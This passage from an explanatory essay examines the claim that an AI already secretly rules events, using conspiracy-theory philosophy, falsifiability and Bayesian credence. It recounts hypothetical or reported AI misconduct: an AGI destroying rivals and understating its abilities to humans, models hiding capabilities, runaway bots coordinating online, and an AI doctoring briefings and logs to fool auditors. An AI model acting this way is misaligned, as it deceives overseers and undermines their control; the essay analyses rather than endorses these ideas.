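# Claims that an AI already secretly controls events: conspiracy theories, unfalsifiability and evidence

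## What the claim says and who makes it

The hidden-rule hypothesis is the claim that an artificial intelligence with aims of its own already decides important events while people believe that humans do. People raise it in forum threads, personal essays and podcasts, usually as a question. Most of them mean an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, or a superintelligence, which does such work far better than anyone. The idea is also familiar from fiction. In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, AIs that appear to serve humanity have secretly taken control of it, and in the computer game *Endgame: Singularity*, the player is an AI that loses if humanity agrees that it exists.

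### The people who raise it

In 2022 two commenters on LessWrong, an internet forum about AI and reasoning, argued about how an AI could take over the world. One asked whether anybody could tell if "Q", the anonymous figure behind the QAnon conspiracy movement, were an AI posting on a message board, and asked the same about Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. The other thought people could tell, because the movement would start to achieve an AI's goals, such as keeping people from building rival AIs. The first commenter then said that Q was not an AI. The example was meant to show how much a persona nobody has ever seen can do. The first commenter also weakened the claim that "nobody would notice" to the claim that nobody would notice in time to organise everyone else.

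An older thread on the same forum came closer to an assertion. About nine years after Bitcoin began, a user wrote that Nakamoto's untouched coins, then worth about $6.8 billion, proved that the inventor was dead, in prison or not human. Others replied that Nakamoto might have lost the keys, or destroyed them before the coins were worth much. Even the first user was imagining an AI that was getting rich rather than one that governed.

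The pseudonymous A. Nobody posted a longer essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. It describes a war between AGIs that no human sees. The attacker maps its rival's servers and backups, destroys them all in one strike, and makes the damage look like an ordinary technical failure. Afterwards the winner understates its abilities in its reports so that humans find it boring. A. Nobody admits to being "very firmly in the realms of speculation" but later calls such a war a near certainty if several AGIs ever emerge. A. Nobody also writes that the world is nowhere near AGI yet, so the essay is a prediction rather than a claim about today.

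*Would we know if AGI is already born?*, an essay by the blogger silverjaanus from about the middle of 2026, comes closer to a claim about the present. Much of it gives reasons for doubt. A leading model fills several terabytes and would take about three days to download over a good home connection. Its chips have to be side by side to work at normal speed, so a copy spread across the world's phones and televisions would take hours to produce a sentence, and the owners would notice their devices running hot. On the other side, researchers have made computers leak data through fan noise, models can be made much smaller, and people can run errands for a machine without knowing it. silverjaanus suggests that an AGI might be nudging people to build the data centres it needs. The essay leaves the question open and ends by remarking that an absence of traces means only that there are no traces.

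A 2020 post on a science forum, *How we nkow if A.I singularity, has already happened?*, presents the most extreme version of the claim with the least commitment. Its author asks whether the pandemic and political turmoil of that year were steps in a superintelligent AI's schedule, but never asserts that they were, and offers no evidence beyond how strange the year had been.

The idea reached a much larger audience in July 2025, when the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Rogan asked whether an advanced AI might already be hiding its abilities, and Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* quotes Yampolskiy's reply: "We would not know. And some people think it's already happening." Yampolskiy was reporting other people's belief that AI systems are hiding their abilities, which a system could do without controlling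 events.

None of these people asserts the hypothesis outright. It is hard to say how many members of the public believe it. The closest survey evidence is now three years old and is about whether AI is sentient. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in a representative survey of US adults in 2023, 20.0% of respondents said that some AI was already sentient, meaning able to have experiences. The survey had no question about whether an AI secretly governs, and a person could easily think that a chatbot has feelings but no power.

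### Four conditions

The examples differ enough that it helps to define the hypothesis, which requires four conditions to hold at once.

1. There is an AI agent: one system, or several acting together, that pursues goals and chooses the means to them.
2. The agent has aims of its own, in the sense that no person or group is directing it towards the outcomes it seeks.
3. It has decisive influence. Important decisions come out as they do because of its aims, and would have come out differently if its aims had been different.
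4. It conceals this, so that people go on believing that humans decide.

A good way to see what each condition does is to take it away and look at what is left.

Without concealment, the claim would describe only the open use of AI in government. If a finance ministry announced that a model now sets its budget and that officials merely sign it, many people would object, and they could do so because they had been told. One forum commenter has pointed out that "AI takeover", read literally, covers a peaceful future in which AIs gain legal rights and people hire them to run society. That would be rule by AI with nothing hidden. For the claim to hold, only what the AI does with its influence has to be secret. Its existence and abilities could be public, and it could even be a famous product with millions of users.

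Without the agent, the claim describes a gradual loss of human influence that nobody planned. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output, and around 60% of output goes to pay for labour, so firms must attend to what people want and what people can do. If AI does the work instead, that dependence weakens. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose out to companies that drop it, and the winners can spend their money pushing policy and opinion towards further automation. They stress that all of this can happen "without any coordinated power-seeking" by the machines.

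People most easily confuse this case with hidden rule, because in both humans may lose control without noticing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a phase in which growth is rapid and people are well off in absolute terms, which could mask the shift in who makes the economic decisions. But no agent is hiding this shift by destroying records or misleading investigators, so economists could measure it with ordinary statistics. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that individual humans still guided most economic activity, and that automated systems made only a small share of the choices, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendation.

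If the AI has no aims of its own, the claim becomes one about people who use AI in secret. In the LessWrong question *What are the chances that superhuman agents are already…*, the author wondered whether developers were covertly testing superhuman systems online, but was not certain that the premise held up. The author suggested looking for anonymous investors who keep beating the market, new gaming accounts with flawless tactics, and code repositories that grow at an inhuman pace. Sometimes the suspicion is almost entirely about people and their motives. Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, an article in the magazine The New American, asks whether warnings that AI could wipe out humanity are an excuse for global control. Even a full confession from the people under suspicion would not show whether an AI was in charge.

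An AI's aims can be hard to separate from its makers' aims. The 2020 forum post imagines an AI that people had programmed to save the planet and that may have concluded that the best way was to wipe them out. It seems right to count those aims as the AI's own, because the definition depends on who directs the outcome now, regardless of where the goal first came from. People supplied the original goal, but no person chose the AI's method or is directing it now.

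AI agents that misbehave without decisive influence are only isolated cases of misbehaviour, and there are real examples. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported in September that runaway bots had got onto the internet over the summer and, in at least one instance, had coordinated with one another there. Such events matter to the hypothesis because they make it harder to insist that AI systems never act outside their instructions. They are still far from governing, since getting onto a network without permission does not by itself change any government decision. Yampolskiy's AI that plays dumb also lacks decisive influence, because it hides an ability it has not yet used to rule.

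### A version that can fail and a version that cannot

The four conditions leave a great deal open, including which AI is supposed to be in charge and since when. A specific version of the hypothesis fills in those blanks. Here is one:

The claim is that since mid-2025 one AI system has steered the main decisions of several governments and AI companies towards its own ends, through people who do not know they are being used.

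Investigators could check each part of that sentence, so people could discover if this version of the claim is false. The date means that decisions from 2024 should show no sign of the AI's influence, and that something should have changed in the middle of 2025. "One AI system" means that the decisions of governments with different interests should lean in a common direction. "Through people who do not know it" means that ministers, advisers and executives receive briefings, forecasts or messages that the AI has shaped, and act on them in good faith. There must then be channels between the system and those people, which somebody could examine. The sentence is still vague about the AI's goals. Anyone who wanted a sharper test could specify some, for instance that the system aims to get as much computing power as it can, which is roughly what silverjaanus has in mind.

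The total-concealment version keeps the four conditions and adds that the AI can hide or fake any evidence. On this version, if auditors find nothing in the logs, the AI has edited them, and if a minister can explain exactly why she made a decision, the AI arranged for her to have the explanation. Every possible observation is compatible with this version, so an investigator has no way to test it. There is also no obvious reason why the AI would fake only the news about AI. In another LessWrong discussion from 2022, a commenter observed that a superintelligent cover-up good enough to hide an AGI could just as well have people believing that they live in the 1800s.

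People shift from one version to the other, sometimes within a single piece of writing. A. Nobody lists things that would strengthen the case for a silent war: advanced AI projects that fail beyond repair for no visible reason, damage to a model's internal data that looks deliberate, and researchers who start to suspect that something is off. This list is at least the start of a specific version. But the same essay also says that a truly superintelligent AGI would foresee the risk of humans spotting the pattern and make its methods undetectable. If that is right, the list loses most of its use, because the absence of suspicious failures would fit the theory just as well.

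The two versions also differ in how much power they give the AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. A singleton could be a world government or an AI, and it could rule openly or in secret. The AI in the specific version above need not be one, because it steers only several governments, and others outside its reach might notice it and object. An AI that can fake any evidence anywhere would have to outmatch every independent laboratory, intelligence service and rival AI, so it would probably be a singleton.

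### Degrees of belief, and the difference between now and later

Almost nobody asserts the hypothesis but many people wonder about it, so a yes or no doesn't capture their views well. Philosophers and statisticians use the word "credence" for a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who knows only that a die is fair should have a credence of one in six, or about 0.17, that the next throw will be a four. A person who says that an AI secretly runs the world is expressing a credence near 1, while someone who asks "how would we know?" may mean only that their credence is above 0, and it could be very small.

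A prior is the credence someone holds before considering a particular piece of evidence. A doctor who knows that one patient in a hundred has a certain disease starts with a prior of 0.01 and revises it after seeing a test result. The revised credence then becomes the prior for the next test. A specific version of a hypothesis can never deserve a higher credence than the general hypothesis, because it is only one of many ways the general hypothesis could be true. Adding detail therefore makes a claim less likely to be right, though it also makes the claim easier to test.

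The hypothesis is about the present, while a much larger literature forecasts the future. In *A grim stealth takeoff scenario*, michael-dean-k (2025) tells of a leading laboratory whose experiment with self-improving AI succeeds and seems to be contained, and offers the story as part of mapping AI's possible futures. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the gradual scenarios and contrasts them with older accounts in which AI systems seize control rapidly. Both the gradual and the rapid scenarios describe something that might happen. Someone could think a takeover within ten years very likely and still put the probability that one has already occurred at practically 0. Anyone who warns that there is still time to prevent a takeover assumes that it hasn't happened yet.

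One argument tries to extend the forecasts to the present. Under a 2022 post about a survey of machine-learning researchers, a commenter noted that some forecast curves for human-level AI rose sharply in the very near future, and reasoned that if the near future is a plausible date, the recent past must be at least somewhat plausible too. The argument has some merit, because a smooth curve would not drop to zero at today's date. But people know much more about last year than about next year, and another commenter replied that the AI industry was too open for anybody to have built such a system unnoticed. The argument also concerns only whether a human-level AI exists. For the hypothesis to be true, that AI would also need aims of its own, decisive control over events and the means to hide that control.

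## Whether it is a conspiracy theory, and what that label settles

Whether the hidden-rule hypothesis is a conspiracy theory depends on the definition, and philosophers have proposed several. They also disagree about whether a theory is any less credible for meeting one. Many people who hear the hypothesis for the first time will call it a conspiracy theory and not examine it further.

### The competing definitions

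The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* defines a conspiracy theory most neutrally, as an explanation in which a conspiracy among a group of agents is a central ingredient. Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, defines a conspiracy as a group's secret plan to influence events partly by covert action. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, requires the group to be relatively small and to have played a significant part in causing the event being explained. Hesse and Weidemann (2025), in *Conspiracy Theories and Religious Worldviews*, allow groups of any size but require the group to systematically try to conceal its influence, because otherwise every meeting closed to the public would be a conspiracy.

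None of these definitions implies that a conspiracy theory is false or that the plotters are wicked. People who plan a surprise party are conspirators, and so were the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944.

The philosopher David Coady adds the condition that the theory must conflict with the official explanation of the event at the time. This fits how people talk about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Blaming al-Qaeda and blaming the US government both involve a conspiracy, but most people call only the theory about the government a conspiracy theory. The drawback is that the label then varies with place and date. Hesse and Weidemann give the example of Alexander Litvinenko, who died of poisoning in 2006. The claim that Russian agents killed him would be a conspiracy theory in Russia but not in the West. Similarly, the claim that Richard Nixon's staff were behind the 1972 Watergate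 burglary would have stopped being a conspiracy theory once officials accepted it. Millson notes in *Conspiracy Theories* that none of its content had changed.

Pejorative definitions treat every conspiracy theory as defective. In 2019 Wikipedia defined one as an explanation that invokes a conspiracy by sinister and powerful actors when other explanations are more probable. Napolitano, in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, notes that people often use the term for theories that nobody should believe, and she applies it to beliefs closed to counter-evidence. Tsapos (2025), in *Dimensions of Conspiracy*, treats the label as a rhetorical tool for implying that someone is irrational or paranoid. Pigden, in *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, gives an example from 2005, when Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, dismissed as a conspiracy theory a report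 that President Bush had discussed bombing the broadcaster al-Jazeera. The report came from a leaked memo, and the British authorities were prosecuting the people who had leaked it.

From here on, the running example is the specific version of the hypothesis, in which one AI secretly steers several governments. Under Wikipedia's definition, people can call this a conspiracy theory only after deciding that other explanations are more probable. Using the label as a reason not to investigate would therefore be circular, because applying it depends on the result of an investigation.

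It is also unclear which official account the example contradicts. The Nixon White House denied its part in Watergate, but governments do not normally deny that an AI runs them. They give reasons for particular decisions. If a finance minister says she cut spending because the forecasts showed a growing deficit, her statement could be true even if an AI had doctored the forecasts. The claim instead contradicts the unstated assumption that the forecasts were honest. Keeley allows for this by counting "obvious" accounts as well as official ones.

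The hypothesis also differs from Watergate in that it would stop being true if it became the accepted official account of the present, because the AI's rule would no longer be hidden.

### Whether one AI can conspire

The neutral definitions raise a different difficulty because they all require a group. Keeley writes that "a conspiracy of one is no conspiracy at all". Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, likewise requires two or more people working together in secret. Read strictly, these definitions exclude the running example, which has only one plotter.

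Whether the plotter is human matters less. Philosophers regularly discuss the theory that interdimensional lizards secretly rule the planet, and they call it a conspiracy theory without asking whether a lizard can be a person. An AI that pursues goals and hides its actions seems at least as good a candidate for a conspirator.

The closest parallel to a lone hidden AI is a single God. Hesse and Weidemann agree with a later paper of Keeley's that "conspiracy" is a questionable word when only one entity acts in secret. Yet *Is a belief in providence the same as a belief in conspiracy?* (2018) finds "the flavor of conspiracy theory" in the belief that God works behind the scenes for his own ends. The same seems about right for the AI claim, which has the hidden purpose and misled public of a conspiracy theory and lacks only a group of conspirators.

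AI systems add a complication, because a company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. Whether the copies are one agent or many seems to depend on how they work together. If they share one memory and one plan, and each just carries out its part, they are a single agent running on many machines, and there is no conspiracy. But if each copy keeps its own records and has to message the others to agree on what to do, one copy could misunderstand the plan, refuse to join in or report it to a human. People who plot together run the same risks, so it seems fair to call these copies conspirators even if they all started with the same goals.

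In an intermediate case, identical copies of an AI might all hide the same thing in the same circumstances without ever communicating. They would be acting alike without having agreed on anything, like drivers who each slow down when they see a police car. They would not be conspiring under Pigden's definition, which requires a group to have a plan.

The AI in the running example also has human helpers, and if they counted as conspirators, the AI would be part of a group. Dentith writes that some members of a conspiracy may be lackeys or even "unwitting conspirators". Staff at the US National Security Agency, for example, need not have known that the agency had illegally collected the data they were processing. Other accounts are stricter. Millson ties membership to how much people know about the plan and how much influence they have over it, and the finance minister with the doctored forecasts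 has neither. The philosopher Pete Mandik requires conspirators to intend the event and to intend to keep their part in it secret. The minister intends the cut, but she is hiding nothing. Even Dentith's lackeys serve a plan that at least two other people share, whereas here only the AI has a plan, so it is more natural to call the minister a victim of the deception.

If one official in the story discovered the AI and agreed to keep quiet, there would be two plotters. The story would then meet every neutral definition of a conspiracy theory, even though the AI would be no more powerful than before.

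The number of plotters does matter to the familiar objection that somebody would have talked. Keeley finds it implausible that no member of a guilty agency would confess, if only to a lover or relative. A lone AI has no accomplice who could confess. Its helpers could describe what they saw, such as a briefing that nobody remembers writing, but they could not reveal a plan they had never heard of. So the objection is weaker against the running example than against most conspiracy theories, though this is not evidence that the example is true.

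### Popper's attack and Pigden's reply

The philosophical case against conspiracy theories begins with Karl Popper, who attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. According to that theory, explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. Popper thought this was a secular version of the belief in Homer's gods, whose intrigues decided what happened at Troy. He accepted that people conspire, but he held that few conspiracies succeed in the end, because things seldom turn out as anybody intended. He thought social science should explain these unintended results.

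Pigden replies that Popper refuted a view that nobody holds. The view, taken literally, is that plotters are behind every social phenomenon, that plotting is enough to bring it about, and that the plotters always get what they want. Even politicians who see plots everywhere don't believe this, since they try to foil the plots and so must think plots can fail. People may still plot a great deal even if they don't plot everything. Failed plots can also change history, as when the unsuccessful coup against Mikhail Gorbachev led to the break-up of the Soviet Union. Other plots succeed, as in 1688, when noblemen, army officers and James II's daughter conspired with William of Orange and James lost his throne.

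Galbraith (2022) argues in *Pigden Revisited, or In Defence of Popper's Critique of the Conspiracy Theory* that Pigden misread Popper, who was criticizing a kind of social science that looks only for human intentions. If so, Popper was never arguing against particular conspiracy theories, and people who quote him to dismiss one are misusing him.

The specific version of the hidden-rule hypothesis is the kind of claim that Pigden defends. It concerns one agent, certain decisions and a limited period, and leaves everything else to accident and ordinary politics. Still, Popper's point about failure is more of a problem for it than for most conspiracy theories. A theory about a plot can be true even if the plot failed, but an AI rules governments only if its attempts to steer them succeed. It would need a long run of successes, achieved through ministers who misread briefings, lose votes and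 change their minds. Keeley similarly argues that society contains too many people with their own goals for a small group of human plotters to control. An AI might plan better than such a group, but it would have to manage just as many people.

The total-concealment version comes much closer to the view that Popper attacked. It holds that the AI has arranged whatever an investigator finds, but does not explain how. Pigden says that the literal conspiracy theory of society gives plotters "god-like powers", and this version gives the AI the same kind of power. Keeley says that conspirators act in secret because they are not omnipotent and other people would obstruct them. It is hard to see who could obstruct an AI that can fake any evidence, or why it would bother to hide.

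Pigden also describes a historical case in which a plot and a lucky accident would have looked the same from outside. When George II came to the British throne, he put off announcing who would be prime minister, and rival factions in Parliament bid for his favour by voting him a larger allowance. Perhaps Queen Caroline saw the advantage and advised him to wait, or perhaps he was slow to decide and got lucky. The courtier Lord Hervey, who was there, would not commit himself to either explanation. Pigden suggests looking for memoranda between the king and queen, and for anything other courtiers overheard.

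The same caution applies to silverjaanus's idea about data centres. A hidden AI would benefit from a building boom, but that does not show it planned one, because companies competing for customers could produce a boom without its help.

### Judging the class or judging the case

Generalists think that being a conspiracy theory counts against a theory. Particularists think that people should judge each one on its own evidence. The generalist argument goes roughly like this:

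1. Conspiracy theories tend to share a defect.
2. A theory with that defect deserves less trust than a theory without it.
3. So it is reasonable to distrust a conspiracy theory before examining its details.

Generalists disagree about what is wrong with conspiracy theories. The Blog of the APA's *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020) describes one possible defect, which is that a believer can always rescue the theory by adding more conspirators or making them smarter and more powerful. The philosopher Neil Levy suggests another, which is that such theories contradict the experts and institutions whose job is to find out what is true.

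Pigden gives the fullest particularist argument:

1. A conspiracy theory is a theory that posits a conspiracy.
2. History is full of conspiracies, and some events, such as coups, make no sense without one.
3. So people who refused to believe or investigate conspiracy theories would have to give up much of known history, and could hold nobody responsible for most political crimes.
4. It is irrational to follow a rule with those results.
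5. So people should be willing to investigate conspiracy theories, and to believe the ones that the evidence supports.

Plenty of evidence supports the claim about history. Under the rule Pigden rejects, the reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein should never have investigated Watergate. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme to infiltrate and disrupt political groups, including civil rights organisations. In MK-Ultra, which began in 1953, the CIA tested LSD and other drugs on people, some of whom did not know they were taking part. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, adds the Moscow show trials of the 1930s and the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

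Generalists do not deny any of this. Much of the dispute is about Pigden's first premise, the definition of "conspiracy theory". If the term covers only unfounded theories, generalists can easily show that they share a defect, and Watergate is no longer a counterexample. If it covers every theory about a conspiracy, many of them are true, and generalists have to explain what is wrong with the rest.

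Keeley tried to separate bad conspiracy theories from good ones by listing the marks of those that do not deserve belief. Such theories contradict a received account, assume bad intentions, connect events that seem unrelated and involve a closely guarded secret. They also rely on "errant data", which are facts that the received account contradicts or leaves unexplained. Keeley concluded that the list could not separate the two kinds, because the true theories about Watergate and Iran-Contra have all five marks.

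The running example has fewer of these features. It contradicts what people take for granted, connects decisions in different countries and involves a secret, but it leaves open whether the AI's aims are bad, and it comes with hardly any errant data. Doubts about the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 started from odd details, such as Timothy McVeigh driving away in a car without number plates. People usually start by noticing that hidden AI rule seems possible, and only then look for odd details.

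The confirmed conspiracies are also poor evidence that an AI secretly controls events. They show that officials sometimes deceive the public on a large scale and for years, but all the known plotters were human.

Dentith, a particularist, accepts that some features of a conspiracy theory justify what they call weak suspicion. The theory may have lasted for years without gaining evidence, repeat an old story that investigators have discredited, be fantastical, or involve a plot that its members would have had good reason to betray. The running example repeats the old story of the secret rulers of the world, and many people will find it fantastical. But it is too recent to have gone years without gaining evidence, and it has no members who could betray it. Weak suspicion is enough to justify treating the claim as unwarranted for now. It also helps people decide which theories to investigate,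 since nobody can investigate them all.

Strong suspicion of a theory, which can extend to thinking it false, is justified only if somebody has investigated it. Dentith's example is the charge that climate scientists fake their results. Investigators have repeatedly found nothing to support it, but the scientists could still start exaggerating tomorrow, and new evidence that they had done so would need a fresh investigation. Similarly, if auditors found that one AI model had been secretly rewriting the briefings of several governments, the claim of secret AI control could no longer be dismissed for resembling the theory that lizards secretly rule the world.

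## When a belief is closed to evidence

People often reject a theory as unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would contradict it. Karl Popper introduced the idea to distinguish science from other ways of explaining the world. Einstein's general theory of relativity was falsifiable because it implied that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by a certain angle, and the astronomers who photographed stars during the solar eclipse of 1919 could have found a different angle. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save the child, a follower of Adler could say that each man was proving his courage to himself. Adler's followers thought that explaining such opposite behaviour was a strength of the theory, but Popper considered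 it a weakness.

The specific version of the hidden-rule hypothesis makes predictions that could prove false, as Einstein's theory did. The total-concealment version makes no such predictions, because its AI can hide or fake anything. Popper's test is harder to apply than this contrast suggests, especially to theories about secret plots.

### Why one failed prediction settles little

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that physicists never test a theory by itself. To get a prediction, they have to add supporting assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the telescope works. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to beliefs in general.

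Suppose investigators test the running example by searching an AI system's logs for messages to ministers' offices, and find none. They have tested the claim together with the assumptions that the logs are complete and that they searched the right machines. A supporter can keep the claim by rejecting one of these assumptions, without contradicting any observation.

Scientists do this too, sometimes successfully. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of those calculations, later proposed an unseen planet near the sun to explain why Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction. Nobody confirmed that planet, and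 Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to distinguish reasonable ways of defending a theory against contrary evidence from unreasonable ones. He described science as a set of research programmes, each with a core that its supporters will not give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they are willing to change. A programme is progressive if changes to the belt lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away contrary results after the fact. In 2002 the philosopher Steve Clarke argued that many conspiracy theories are degenerating programmes.

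Suppose a supporter of the theory in the running example responds to the clean logs by saying that the AI edits records on its own servers but cannot reach the network provider's. This makes a new prediction, that the two sets of records will disagree, and a mismatch would support the theory. If the records matched and the supporter then said that the AI had edited both, the theory would survive, but with no new evidence for it.

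Lakatos did not say when people should abandon a degenerating programme, and the philosopher Lee Basham has raised this objection against Clarke. Such a programme can also recover. Clarke has since blamed people rather than theories, because supporters can protect any theory forever if they keep changing its auxiliary hypotheses.

### When someone may be planting the evidence

Keeley thought falsifiability was the wrong test for theories about conspiracies. Neutrinos are hard to detect because they pass through almost everything, whereas conspirators actively try to avoid detection. Someone who suspects a plot therefore has reason to expect false evidence from the start, and isn't inventing that expectation just to save the theory. Richard Nixon and Oliver North, the White House aide at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair, both used their positions to divert investigators. An investigator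 who dropped every theory at the first contrary evidence might have missed both conspiracies.

Keeley instead objects that believers must distrust more and more people and institutions to maintain a failing conspiracy theory. One theory about the Oklahoma City bombing began with a few agents of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms covering up their own incompetence. The FBI investigated and reported no such plot, so believers had to add the FBI to the plot. Reporters found nothing either, so believers had to add some of them too. Most people have never checked that gold is an element or that the platypus is a mammal. They rely on institutions for this, and someone who distrusts enough institutions loses the grounds for almost every belief. Keeley quotes the writer Robert Anton Wilson, who says of Holocaust denial that a conspiracy that could fake six million deaths could deceive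 people about anything, including whether the Second World War took place.

In Keeley's example, the theory gets less believable partly because each new institution adds people who would have to keep quiet. In the running example, the AI is still the only plotter however many auditors find nothing, but believers have to suppose that it is more capable each time. It must fool the company's auditors, then the government's inspectors, then a rival company's engineers, without making a mistake that any of them notices.

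People think a hidden AI is possible because laboratories, journals and newspapers have told them what AI systems can do. If believers think the AI controls those sources, they can no longer rely on them as evidence that such an AI could exist.

### Whether complete immunity can be rational

Keeley's argument shows that some resistance to evidence is reasonable, but Napolitano argues that complete resistance never is. She is concerned with self-insulated beliefs, which are beliefs in a conspiracy whose holders dismiss any counter-evidence they might come across in normal circumstances as the conspirators' work. A belief can still be self-insulated if its holder would give it up after using a time machine or consulting an all-knowing oracle.

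The argument runs as follows:

1. Counter-evidence leaves a rational person's belief unchanged only if the person is already certain, or if the evidence is irrelevant because it is equally probable whether or not the conspiracy exists.
2. Nobody can rationally be certain that a secret plot exists.
3. So a belief that is rationally immune to all counter-evidence would need all of that evidence to be irrelevant.
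4. All of it is irrelevant only to a claim so general that it predicts nothing in particular.
5. A claim like that explains too little to deserve belief.
6. So nobody can rationally hold a self-insulated belief in a conspiracy.

The first step follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences. Write P(C) for the credence that there is a conspiracy, and P(E|C) for the probability of finding evidence E if there is one. Learning E then changes the credence by this amount:

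P(C) × (1 − P(C)) × [P(E|C) − P(E|not C)] ÷ P(E)

The result is zero, meaning the credence stays exactly where it was, only if one of the three multiplied terms is zero. The first is zero for someone certain there is no conspiracy, the second for someone certain there is one, and the third when the evidence is irrelevant.

People learn about secret plots from documents, witnesses and inference, any of which could mislead, so certainty about a plot is not justified. Napolitano adds that certainty would be a different fault from self-insulation. Someone who is certain has no need to dismiss contrary evidence as part of a cover-up, since no evidence could lower a credence of 1.

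To show when evidence is irrelevant, she splits a conspiratorial explanation into a conspiracy claim, about what was done and by whom, and a cover-up claim, about how the conspirators are hiding it. In her general example, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were part of a conspiracy by agents who are hiding the truth. If investigators find no explosives, a believer can say that they may be lying or that the conspirators may have used another method. In her specific example, government officials had nano-thermite, a material that burns hot enough to cut steel, planted in the beams of the Twin Towers. That version can be refuted, because it would have taken an enormous amount of thermite, and investigators did not find enough residue.

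The hidden-rule hypothesis divides in the same way:

- General claim: an AI is behind what governments do, and it is hiding this.
- Specific claim: since mid-2025 one AI system has steered several governments by altering the briefings that officials read, and it hides this by restoring the original files afterwards.

If the specific claim were true, briefings printed on the day would differ from the files now on the ministries' computers. If the printouts matched the files in every ministry, a rational supporter would have to become less confident. The supporter could say that the AI had also arranged for someone to replace the printouts, but this is a new cover-up claim, made up because the old one failed. The general claim would survive the comparison because it includes nothing about briefings. A claim that the AI has unlimited power to deceive would also survive, and Napolitano thinks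 no real predictions would follow from it either.

The fifth step is the most open to dispute. Napolitano gives two reasons for it. First, it is hard to see what could support the general claim except disbelief in the usual account, which is not evidence of a conspiracy. Second, if there is real evidence, some more specific claim will explain it better, and people should prefer that one. "Prefer" cannot mean "have more confidence in", because a specific claim is never more probable than the general one. A better reason to prefer the specific claim seems to be that a vague one is useless to an investigator. A person can reasonably give the general claim some small credence, but cannot count it as a success that the claim has not been refuted.

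In 2019 Keeley added that theories about people are harder to falsify than theories about nature, because people can read the theories and change their behaviour. If conspirators do this, a failed prediction need not count against the theory. An AI could read theories of this kind, since people post them on public forums. Napolitano replies that if a plotter could spoil every prediction, we should suspend judgement. She also notes that plotters cannot change what they have already done. An AI that learned of the suspicion today could stop altering briefings, but it could not undo its changes to the ones officials read in 2025.

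Another objection is that people may have good reasons to distrust the sources of counter-evidence. Napolitano imagines Anna, who believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are hiding it. If Anna already had independent reasons to distrust doctors, scientists and journalists, she could reasonably ignore what they say, and her belief would not be self-insulated. But if she starts to distrust a source only because it contradicts her, she is irrational. Similarly, a person might reasonably discount an AI company's report on its own model because the company has money at stake. But someone who trusted an outside auditor until the audit found nothing, and then decided that the AI must have compromised the auditor, would be insulating their belief from evidence.

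### How closed believers really are

Particularists can accept nearly all of this and still deny that it counts against conspiracy theories as a class. Critics often call such theories "self-sealing", and the word has at least three meanings.

A belief can be self-sealing in three senses. In the first, its supporters could always rescue it by adding enough assumptions, which Duhem argued is true of every theory, including Newton's. In the second, the people who hold it resist counter-evidence to some degree. This is true of most firmly held beliefs, and it can be sensible. For example, a person who questions a forensic report may have grounds for doing so, because the whistleblower Frederic Whitehurst revealed in the 1990s that the FBI's crime laboratory had produced misleading evidence. Only the third sense, in which no counter-evidence would ever change a person's mind, describes a clear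 fault.

The evidence that most believers are immune to counterevidence is weak. Napolitano appeals to the frustrating experience of arguing with a conspiracy theorist, but conspiracy theorists find their critics frustrating too. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this more directly by having believers discuss their theory with an AI that answered with evidence. These short conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted, even among people whose belief was deeply entrenched. Much of the belief remained, but a drop of that size would be unexpected in people who are immune to evidence.

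The result may not carry over to people who suspect an AI of secretly ruling the world, since they have an obvious reason to distrust an AI that tells them otherwise. But most people who raise the hypothesis are asking about it rather than asserting it, so they haven't yet made up their minds. Napolitano's account allows for this because she treats self-insulation as a feature of how a person holds a belief, so two people could believe the running example word for word and only one of them might be impossible to persuade.

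### What it costs to rescue a theory

Resistance to evidence comes in degrees, so it would help to measure it. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, use a formula for sharing the blame when a central belief and an auxiliary hypothesis together make a false prediction. They take the formula from earlier work by the philosopher Michael Strevens. If *h* is the credence in the central belief beforehand, and *x* is the credence that the auxiliary hypothesis holds if the central belief is true, then the credence in the central belief afterwards is:

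*h* × (1 − *x*) ÷ (1 − *x* × *h*)

The formula assumes that the failed prediction matters only because it shows that the two cannot both be true.

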